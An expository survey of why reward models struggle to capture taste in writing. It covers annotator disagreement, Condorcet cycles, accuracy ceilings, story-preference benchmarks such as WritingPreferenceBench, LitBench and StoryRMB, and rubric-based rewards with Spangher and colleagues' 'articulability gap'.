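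Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model still ranks responses by average benefit if the hidden context adds random noise with the same distribution to every response. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreement about particular kinds of response does not, because it affects some responses more than others.

HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels correctly predicted 72.6% of new helpfulness choices. Training on both sets of labels reduced this to 68.2%. The combined model had more data, but the added labels were based on a different criterion, and nothing in the input indicated which criterion applied to each label.

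### Preferences that go round in a circle

Majority preferences can even be inconsistent when every individual's are consistent. Suppose three readers rank three poems as follows:

- Reader 1: A, B, C
- Reader 2: B, C, A
- Reader 3: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A single score can't represent it, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

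Bradley–Terry training on these votes gives all three poems the same score, for a loss of 0.693. A model that could treat each pair separately would reach a loss of 0.637 and predict 67% of the readers' choices, while no single ranking can predict more than 56%. The 11-point gap comes from the form of the reward model, which gives each poem a single score.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that, with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This second result assumes that each labeller's ranking is partly random and that every possible ranking has some chance of occurring.

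But a single cycle among thousands of responses would do little damage. If three readers rank three poems at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6% of the time. Readers who share some tastes should produce fewer cycles. Cycles do limit single scores, but they are probably a minor cause of the plateau.

### How often annotators disagree

Most preference datasets publish one label per pair, which hides disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two of them, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and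 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, often giving a pair more than one. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Other causes included formatting (20% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2), unclear requests (20% and 22%), errors in the responses (14% and 24%), and aesthetic taste (14% and 22%), as in the choice between two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

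Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The categories make this plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretations of why annotators might have disagreed. They don't show whether an annotator who chose the shorter necklace answer would choose it again next week.

Style control can miss disagreement about length because it estimates one weight for length across all raters. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, that weight will be close to zero, but differences in length will still make the votes hard to predict.

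Disagreement is a weaker explanation for the plateau on HelpSteer2, one of WorldPM's three subjective tests. The public version of the dataset leaves out samples with high disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues note, and Wang and colleagues describe their test data as carefully filtered.

Some measures also make people look more divided than they are. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, reports that two human annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. But they chose opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In the rest, one of them called a tie.

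Annotators may agree more when they know what to judge. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave three annotators a written criterion for each comparison and discarded 15% of the comparisons because the labels conflicted. That is lower than the rates in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, as one would expect if people often disagree about which quality matters most. However, the rates are only loosely comparable, because the annotators were doctoral students and many of the items were images, audio or video.

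Models do worst where people disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models classify texts and compared their labels with those of a held-out human annotator. Average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each chatbot reply, and all five matched for only about a quarter of the replies. An AI judge also performed better where human agreement was higher.

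In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and found that people often disagreed. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with human ratings when people were divided or thought the responses were about equally good. Some of this drop is statistical, because even a good model's scores will correlate only weakly with human ratings that hardly differ within a group of responses.

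Standard reward models are also poor at identifying which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the size of the gap between a model's two scores could separate strongly divided pairs from the others. Standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Skywork, a leading model, gave the higher-scoring response an average 84% probability of being preferred when annotators agreed on the better response, and 76% when most of them had called a tie. Such a model can't reach the lowest possible loss, even if it always gives the higher score to the response that most people prefer.

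### Do people agree with themselves?

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 pairs a second time, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called that response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

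People's consistency with themselves is not a ceiling either, because a reward model can predict their choices more often than they repeat them. If a person chose the same favourite with a probability of 80% each time, two judgments would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always named the favourite would be right 80% of the time. The study's own reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, close to the rate at which people repeated their own, but the same calculation gives a ceiling of up to about 85%. The ceiling would be lower if people were certain about some pairs and undecided about others, and a sample of ten people is too small to determine it.

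Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger test. Over at least three sessions, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the comparisons came up repeatedly, and on average people changed their answers to them 6% to 20% of the time.

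People's choices were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. This suggests that conflicting qualities cause some of what looks like random noise. Some of the changes weren't random, though, because some people came to rely on fewer features over time. Choosing between two stories probably involves even more qualities, and nobody lists them for the reader.

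*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found evidence that people differ consistently in how much they value certain features of chatbot responses, especially length. It reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses. People who asked for shorter answers in one conversation gave less weight to length in others.

Yet personal information improved the accuracy of predicting people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences together improved it by 1.11. Personal differences could still be large, since half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate an individual's tastes well. But the results suggest that a model can still improve a good deal by learning what people have in common.

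### How much room is left?

The ceiling for a real dataset is hard to estimate. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters for each pair and gives two estimates. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of raters who sided with the majority. The second, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect model would get every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. That figure implies that nearly half of the pairs split 3–2.

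Both estimates are probably too high, because some of the apparent agreement in a small panel is luck. If five people chose by tossing coins, there would always be a majority, and either formula would give a ceiling of about 69%, even though no model can predict coin tosses more than half the time.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found a similar problem in labelling emotions in short texts. Its measure of how close a classifier came to the limit ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 for the same errors, depending on the estimation method. The study's one firm conclusion was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

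Researchers can't calculate a ceiling for Chatbot Arena directly, because each pair has only one vote. The four datasets that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have several judgments per pair, so a ceiling would be easier to calculate for them. For Arena-style votes, the best available evidence is the accuracy some model has already reached, since the ceiling can't be lower than that.

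*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on votes between chatbots, leaving out ties. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary model predicted 74.2% of the winners and a public one predicted 59.6%. On 120 maths prompts, they scored 87.5% and 70.8%. General prompts were harder for both, as one would expect if people disagree about them more. But the public model's errors can't all be due to disagreement, because the proprietary model did much better on the same votes.

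After training on forum data, WorldPM predicted about 63% of Arena votes correctly, making about 37 errors in every 100. If those votes were about as predictable as the ones in DualEval, a better model could have avoided at least 11 of the 37 errors. Disagreement would then explain at most 26 of them, or roughly 70%. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different pairs and 376 votes leave a margin of error of about four points. Disagreement alone also can't explain why training on 12 million more forum pairs didn't reduce the avoidable errors.

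## Can reward models judge writing when correctness and length are equal?

Chatbot Arena votes are a poor test of taste because many concern questions with right answers and length sways many voters. *Beyond Correctness*, a study by ByteDance's Seed group and the open-source research community M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to remove both influences. It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Both texts in a pair should be free of errors and similar in length, so that they differ only in the quality of the writing. On average, scalar reward models chose the human-preferred text 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

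### Building the pairs

Two creative writing instructors drafted outlines for the benchmark's 51 kinds of writing, which include meeting minutes, CVs and product manuals as well as literature. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors checked and revised. One prompt asks for a modern poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and still has a shopping list on its door.

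Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, got facts wrong or ignored the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the response was original and good enough to publish, a 2 meant it was competent but predictable, a 1 meant it was formulaic, and a 0 meant it was fundamentally flawed.

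The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores were at least one point apart, and there was no large difference in length or other obvious distraction. The winning English texts averaged a score of 2.9 and the losing ones 1.6. A gap this wide makes a result near 50% more surprising.

The control for length was loose, however. The English winners averaged 1,450 words and the losers 840. A few very long winners explain much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790 words. A reward model that scores longer texts higher might therefore beat chance. The scores also don't measure taste alone, since the annotators' guidelines covered clarity, following the prompt and, for non-fiction, factual accuracy as well.

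### Headline results and full results

In the study, scalar models scored 52.7%, while generative reward models, which reason in writing before they choose, scored 81.8%. The study concludes that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors and that judging taste may require written reasoning, but the full results are less clear-cut.

| Reward model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
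|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The 81.8% is one generative model's score in one language. The three generative models average about 65% across both languages, so they lead the scalar models by about 12 points, not the 29 that the study emphasises. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B beat the DeepSeek-based generative model of the same size by 25 points in English, although both write out their reasoning, so something else must account for much of its success.

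Unlike some other scalar models, RM-Mistral-7B did better than chance. It scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, while a model that guessed would nearly always score within three points of 50%. AceMath-7B was an odd choice for the test because its developers built it to score solutions to maths problems.

A probable copying error in the English results undermines the study's claim that a reward model with 27 billion parameters does no better than one with 8 billion. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same average and identical scores in seven of the eight genres, which would almost never happen with two different models. Their Chinese scores do differ, and there the 27B and 8B Skywork models are less than a point apart, but they were built on different language models. Size helped among the generative models, which allow a cleaner comparison. The 14B DeepSeek-based model beat the 7B version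 by about 6 points in English and 12 in Chinese.

Despite these problems, the table gives useful evidence about disagreement. If one model can predict 81.8% of the annotators' preferences in English, most of the errors made by models near 50% were avoidable, unless the best model relied on a shortcut such as length.

The study also reports large differences between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry (2 of 11 pairs) and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing (8 of 13). The researchers take such differences as a sign that reward models rely on crude rules for each genre. But a model that guessed would get two or fewer of 11 pairs right about once in 30 attempts, and the results contain dozens of scores based on groups this small.

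The researchers also had 14 general language models choose the better text without special training. The models averaged 53.9% overall, and the best English score was 68.7%, from Doubao-1.5-Pro. But on English scripts, 13 of the 14 scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%, apparently 4 correct out of 23 pairs. Guessing would rarely produce so many wrong answers. The models seem to have judged scripts by a shared standard that the annotators rejected, at least for these few pairs.

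### Newer models as judges

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer language models on 263 of the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The last column gives the share of pairs on which a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Verdict changed with order (%) |
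|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 |

With 263 pairs, the margin of error is about six points, so the ranking of the middle judges means little. Together, the two columns show two different problems. A judge that always picks the first text is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did something similar on 62% of pairs. To reach 58.4% overall, it must have agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the rest. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict when the order changed, but its stable verdicts matched the annotators' only about 57% of the time. Averaging over both orders would barely improve Kimi's accuracy, because its standards seem to differ from the annotators'.

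General ability was a poor predictor of how well a model judged writing. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate judge (70.9%) of whether a long chain of reasoning had reached the right result when no reference answer was provided, but it was close to chance on writing. Giving the judges a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's writing score to 57.2% but changed the other scores in the table by less than two points. Stronger models may do better, but these results give no reason to expect them to improve as fast on writing as on reasoning.

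Language model judges have similar trouble with stories written by people. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of such stories with human ratings. The rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

### Training on readers' votes

These failures could mean that such models cannot learn taste, or only that they have had too little relevant training. Most reward models learn from general-purpose preference data, and stories are a small part of it. If too little relevant training is the cause, training on choices between stories should help a great deal.

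*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and other users vote on them. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with clearly more upvotes as better. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues applied several filters. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner had to be posted later than the loser, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. Winners were still longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This controls for length more strictly than WritingPreferenceBench does.

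The best general judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly predicted readers' preference in 73% of the test pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 58% as a judge. After training on the Reddit pairs, a scalar reward model based on an 8B Llama model scored 78%. Scalar reward models, which scored around 50% on WritingPreferenceBench, can therefore learn a good deal about which stories readers like, even though they give each story only a single score.

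Generative reward models that only named the better story also reached 78%. Training them to write out their reasoning first lowered accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what the WritingPreferenceBench results suggest. The quality of the reasoning may matter more than whether the model reasons at all. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models on a mixture that included LitBench pairs, and rewarded critiques for covering points like those human reviewers raise. This led to higher accuracy on LitBench than rewarding only the right choice.

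More data and larger models did not reliably help. Fein and colleagues trained a 1B scalar model on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times, and its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the rule but had no correction for length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly favoured longer stories. Both results were worse than those from the much smaller filtered set. Larger generative models were no better than small ones without written reasoning. With it, accuracy improved with size but only reached 74%.

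### Training on stories

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from specialised training. Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 prompts with four stories each, and a reward model has to pick the best story, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing models, at 66.3%. Skywork's 27B reward model scored 32.7%, and QRM, another scalar model, scored 14.9%.

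Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 53.5% to 75.0% and that of a Llama model of the same size from 24.3% to 61.4%.

Few of these training pairs record a reader's choice. About 6,000 compare stories by how many people read them on Douban, a Chinese website. In another 30,000, the winner is a human-written story and the loser is the same story after a language model has damaged it, for instance by weakening the plot or a character's motives. About 10,000 more compare two continuations by language models, and the winner is by the model that could see the human writer's continuation. In most of the rest, either a language model picked the winner or the researchers assumed that a larger model's story was better than a smaller one's. When the researchers replaced the damaged-story pairs with an equal number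 of pairs comparing larger and smaller models, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.9%. That is still far above the 53.5% without training, so relevant examples evidently help even when nobody has voted on them.

The gains are harder to interpret because in 509 of the benchmark's 1,133 items, the right answer is the only story by a human. A model could therefore improve by learning to recognise human writing. Existing reward models tend to prefer stories by language models, which could explain how some of them scored below chance. The trained Qwen model's results were less impressive when all four stories came from language models, and the stories it chose had more uneven sentence lengths than the correct answers. Uneven sentence length may be a sign of human authorship that the model learned to reward in place of quality.

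However, the trained reward models can't have learned only to recognise human writing. In another test, a Llama model wrote all the stories, 16 for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. Each reward model picked its favourite. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, the trained models picked the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time.

### Expert scores, crowd votes and popularity

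The evidence so far suggests that specialised training does not teach reward models to judge writing in general. If it did, a model trained on one source of labels should also do well on another. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained a reward model on edits to texts, assuming that an edit reveals what the editor prefers. The model scored 74% on the paper's own test of writing quality, but when Xia and colleagues tried it on StoryRMB, it scored 24.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

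LitBench's reward model did better on new material, but its advantage shrank. Fein and colleagues used it to rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowd workers to compare the highest-ranked story with the lowest. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest 41% of the time, a modest gap for the top and bottom of 64 stories.

Part of the drop comes from what each label measures. An upvote total combines many readers' opinions, so it is more predictable than one crowd worker's choice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) suggests how unpredictable single readers are. In its experiment, 28 writers from graduate creative writing programmes and AI models imitated the styles of 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The same writers, who never judged their own passages,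 and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the results without knowing who had written what.

The writers agreed moderately about quality (kappa 0.41), while the general readers agreed barely more than they would by chance (kappa 0.08). At that level, two readers choose the same passage roughly 55% of the time, as they would if every pair of passages split readers 65/35. In that case, no model could predict a single reader's choice more than about 65% of the time. If LitBench's crowd workers were similar, 57% would be a respectable score.

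The two groups also preferred different texts. When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers chose the AI passages in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. A reward model trained on the general readers' votes would have learned roughly the opposite of the writers' preferences, and more of those votes would have made its predictions more confident.

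Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons people gave in the same kind of comparison. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while expert judges wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar divide and uses it to explain why some studies rate AI stories above human ones and others rate them below. One of the reader types it identifies consists largely of lay readers, who care about readability and rich, varied language.

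The gap between writers and general readers depends on the texts, though. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages to the human-written ones for quality. Its estimated chance of winning was 58% with the writers and 70% with general readers, so a label from either group would usually have favored GPT-4o.

An average can also misrepresent individual preferences. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which Garbacea and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each of 115 voters' chatbot comparisons. On average, the voters' own rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.43 when the researchers used Elo, a rating system from chess, so part of the apparent disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of estimating one person's tastes from few votes.

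Upvotes avoid the problem of small numbers, but they measure popularity on one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and noticed that winners often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. A quiet, well-made story might do badly there but still earn a 3 from WritingPreferenceBench's annotators. People also upvote for social reasons, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

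These differences make it risky to compare 78% on LitBench with 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, but training still improved the same or similar base models by 20 points or more on both story benchmarks. The obstacle is therefore more likely to be a lack of relevant labels than subjectivity itself. A direct test would be to train a scalar reward model on many expert scores of the kind WritingPreferenceBench uses, then evaluate it on that benchmark. None of these studies did so, probably partly because of the cost. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for each set of ten judgments of quality. At that rate, three expert opinions on every pair in LitBench's training set would cost almost $1 million.

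## Can taste be written down as criteria?

Expert labels are expensive partly because an expert has to read every pair. If experts could write down what makes a story good, they would only need to do it once, and a language model could check each new story against their criteria. If the criteria were complete and accurate, judging a story would be much more like checking a sum, and developers would have less need for a learned score.

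Developers call a list of criteria a rubric, and many now train models on rubric scores, especially in fields such as medicine. The method can extend to taste only if people can state what they like. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought people often can't. He used the term tacit knowledge for what people know and use but can't fully put into words, such as how to recognise a face.

### How criteria become a reward

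The first step is to write the criteria. Doctors wrote them for HealthBench, a test of AI health advice, but few developers can afford that for every training prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer as a guide. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 units but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending about 150, four for explaining why the full dose would be risky, and fewer for minor details.

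Next, a language model judge reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met. Some systems allow partial marks. *Writer-R1* (2026), a method for training on open-ended writing, gives each item a whole-number score and divides the total by the maximum. If the judge's output is unusable, the text gets a fixed reward of 0.4.

Finally, a formula combines the marks:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

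Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. Gunjal and colleagues gave their four categories of criteria the weights below.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story takes place in a lighthouse | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| The keeper faces a difficult choice | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| The last line changes the meaning of the first | Optional | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
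| The story avoids stock phrases | Pitfall | 0.9 | Met | Met |

Story A earns 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. Story B also earns 1.9 (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9), so the policy gets the same reward for both. But a reader would probably find B, which is set on a boat, more interesting than A, in which nothing happens.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this lost information. They borrow a statistical model from exam marking, where some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones better than others, and use it to estimate a response's quality from its whole pattern of marks. On four sets of tasks, mainly in medicine and science, this raised the average score by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO training. Gunjal and colleagues took the simpler approach of showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten.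 This gave their best results overall, but the single mark doesn't show how the judge weighs the criteria.

Partial credit helps training because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses. If a policy passes a pass/fail test 10% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the policy will learn nothing from that group. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite search queries. A reward that combined a rubric with a graded search score differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward.

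### Rubric training in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric rewards, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on scores out of ten that the judge gave without a rubric. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

| What the judge had besides the question and response | Policy's HealthBench score (%) |
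|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria doctors wrote | 34.8 |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. So part of the benefit comes from having a good answer to break into parts. HealthBench is also a favourable test for rubrics, because it scores responses against doctors' criteria. The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing, since those questions have an answer key.

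### Rubric training in fiction

A story has no reference answer to break into parts. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used rubric rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on fiction and health advice. A fixed rubric improved the fiction only a little. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 57.5% of the time, and that rate stopped rising after a few hundred training steps even though the reward kept increasing.

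They then made two changes. First, a frozen copy of the original model compares the policy's stories two at a time on one criterion, such as plot. Each story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. Second, training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. With both changes, the win rate rose to 73.9%. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

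This is good evidence that written criteria can improve fiction, at least for a weak writer. The trained model still lost 72% of comparisons with the untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, so much of its improvement may have been in basic competence rather than taste.

When the judge gave absolute marks instead of comparing stories, the win rate in fiction dropped from 73.9% to 55.7%. The same change on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, only reduced the improvement from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but whether a story has a clear plot structure is a matter of degree. To compare two plots, the judge needs a sense of what makes a plot good, which the rubric doesn't supply.

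### Measuring what criteria leave out

The fiction results show that criteria can help, but not how much of people's taste they capture. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them. Most of the judgements are votes, likes and citations recorded only as totals. From this data they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They recorded what had happened to each text, such as whether an editor accepted it, a jury gave it a prize or readers voted for it, rather than asking people to rate it.

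For each task, they compared three predictors, each with more information than the last:

- The first uses only programs. For stories, one program estimates the shape of the plot from paragraph structure and the density of verbs.
- The second adds written criteria, which a language model marks. Examples for stories are that the rhythm holds when read aloud and that small tensions keep the pages turning.
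- The third, the full model, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the texts themselves and people's preferences. It can also use the marks from the other two.

The difference between the second and third predictors is the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that a model can learn from the texts but that the written criteria miss.

Spangher and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC (area under the curve). For story upvotes, AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen popular story higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column below shows how much the programs and criteria together improve on guessing, as a percentage of the full model's improvement. For story upvotes, this is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%.

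| Task | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes on r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Editors' list of the year's best very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | All |
| Joke upvotes on r/Jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes on answers to maths questions | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Acceptance of code changes on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
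| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

Some of the full model's advantage is unrelated to taste, because a story's upvotes can also depend on things like when the author posted it. Spangher and colleagues identified 70 such features and removed the part of the model's score that those features could predict. The model's AUC then fell to about 0.73, which reduces the unwritten share from 43% to roughly 30%.

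Spangher and colleagues applied this correction to 13 tasks, and the full model stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three: story upvotes, citations and one about public comments on regulations, where the lead was within the margin of error. They argue that the correction is too harsh because longer stories may also be better, and it removes the effect of quality along with that of length. They also found that scrambled, meaningless features caused 42% to 73% of the drop in three tasks. Still, the evidence for an articulability gap is much stronger for stories and citations than for most other tasks.

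### Some surprises

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but programs and criteria captured 85% of what the full model could predict about joke upvotes. Programs did much worse in humour, so the predictions depended mostly on the language model that marked the criteria. One of the best criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, a standard account of how jokes work. Another, how shareable the joke is, comes close to asking the judge to guess the number of upvotes. A criterion like that may be easy to write down, but applying it takes knowledge that isn't in the rubric.

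Written criteria didn't fully capture preferences in mathematics and code either, leaving gaps of up to 26% and 28% respectively (the code figure is provisional). The labels record which answers and code changes people chose, and when several answers are correct, people can still prefer the most elegant one. Programs that checked proofs and formulas barely predicted which maths answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear predicted this better.

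Written criteria captured less of the predictable part of crowd votes than of expert selections. In academia, they captured 64% of the predictable part of paper prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap between what was predictable and what criteria captured also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a community holds through shared norms that change too often for anyone to write down. Another possible reason is that editors and juries have to defend their choices, which encourages them to use criteria they can state.

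The comparison is less clear for fiction. Criteria matched the full model on the editors' list of very short stories, but neither predicted it well, and the dataset had only 1,568 stories, compared with 96,080 in the upvote dataset. A small gap can mean that the experts' taste is easy to state, or that the full model had too few examples to learn it. Across all the tasks, though, the gap relative to what was predictable didn't depend on how predictable the task was.

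### Could better criteria close the gap?

The researchers may have missed some good criteria, although they used several automated methods to search for them and also drew on a collection of more than 53,000 that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For story upvotes, AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the trend suggests it would level off at about 0.668.

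To estimate the value of undiscovered criteria, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the last round of searching raised AUC by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, the remaining criteria should add no more than

G × μ / (1 − μ).

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching should add less than 0.003, assuming that searches generally find the most useful criteria first. For five other tasks, including citations, the limit on further gains was above 0.05, so more searching could still narrow those gaps considerably.

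Poor marking is unlikely to explain even half of the story gap that remains after the correction. Spangher and colleagues refined the wording of each criterion until it stopped improving, and estimated that an ideal judge would raise AUC by at most 0.031. Combining the marks in more flexible ways made no difference, and neither did using separate sets of criteria for different kinds of story. The gap was also no larger for texts that the full model could have seen before this training.

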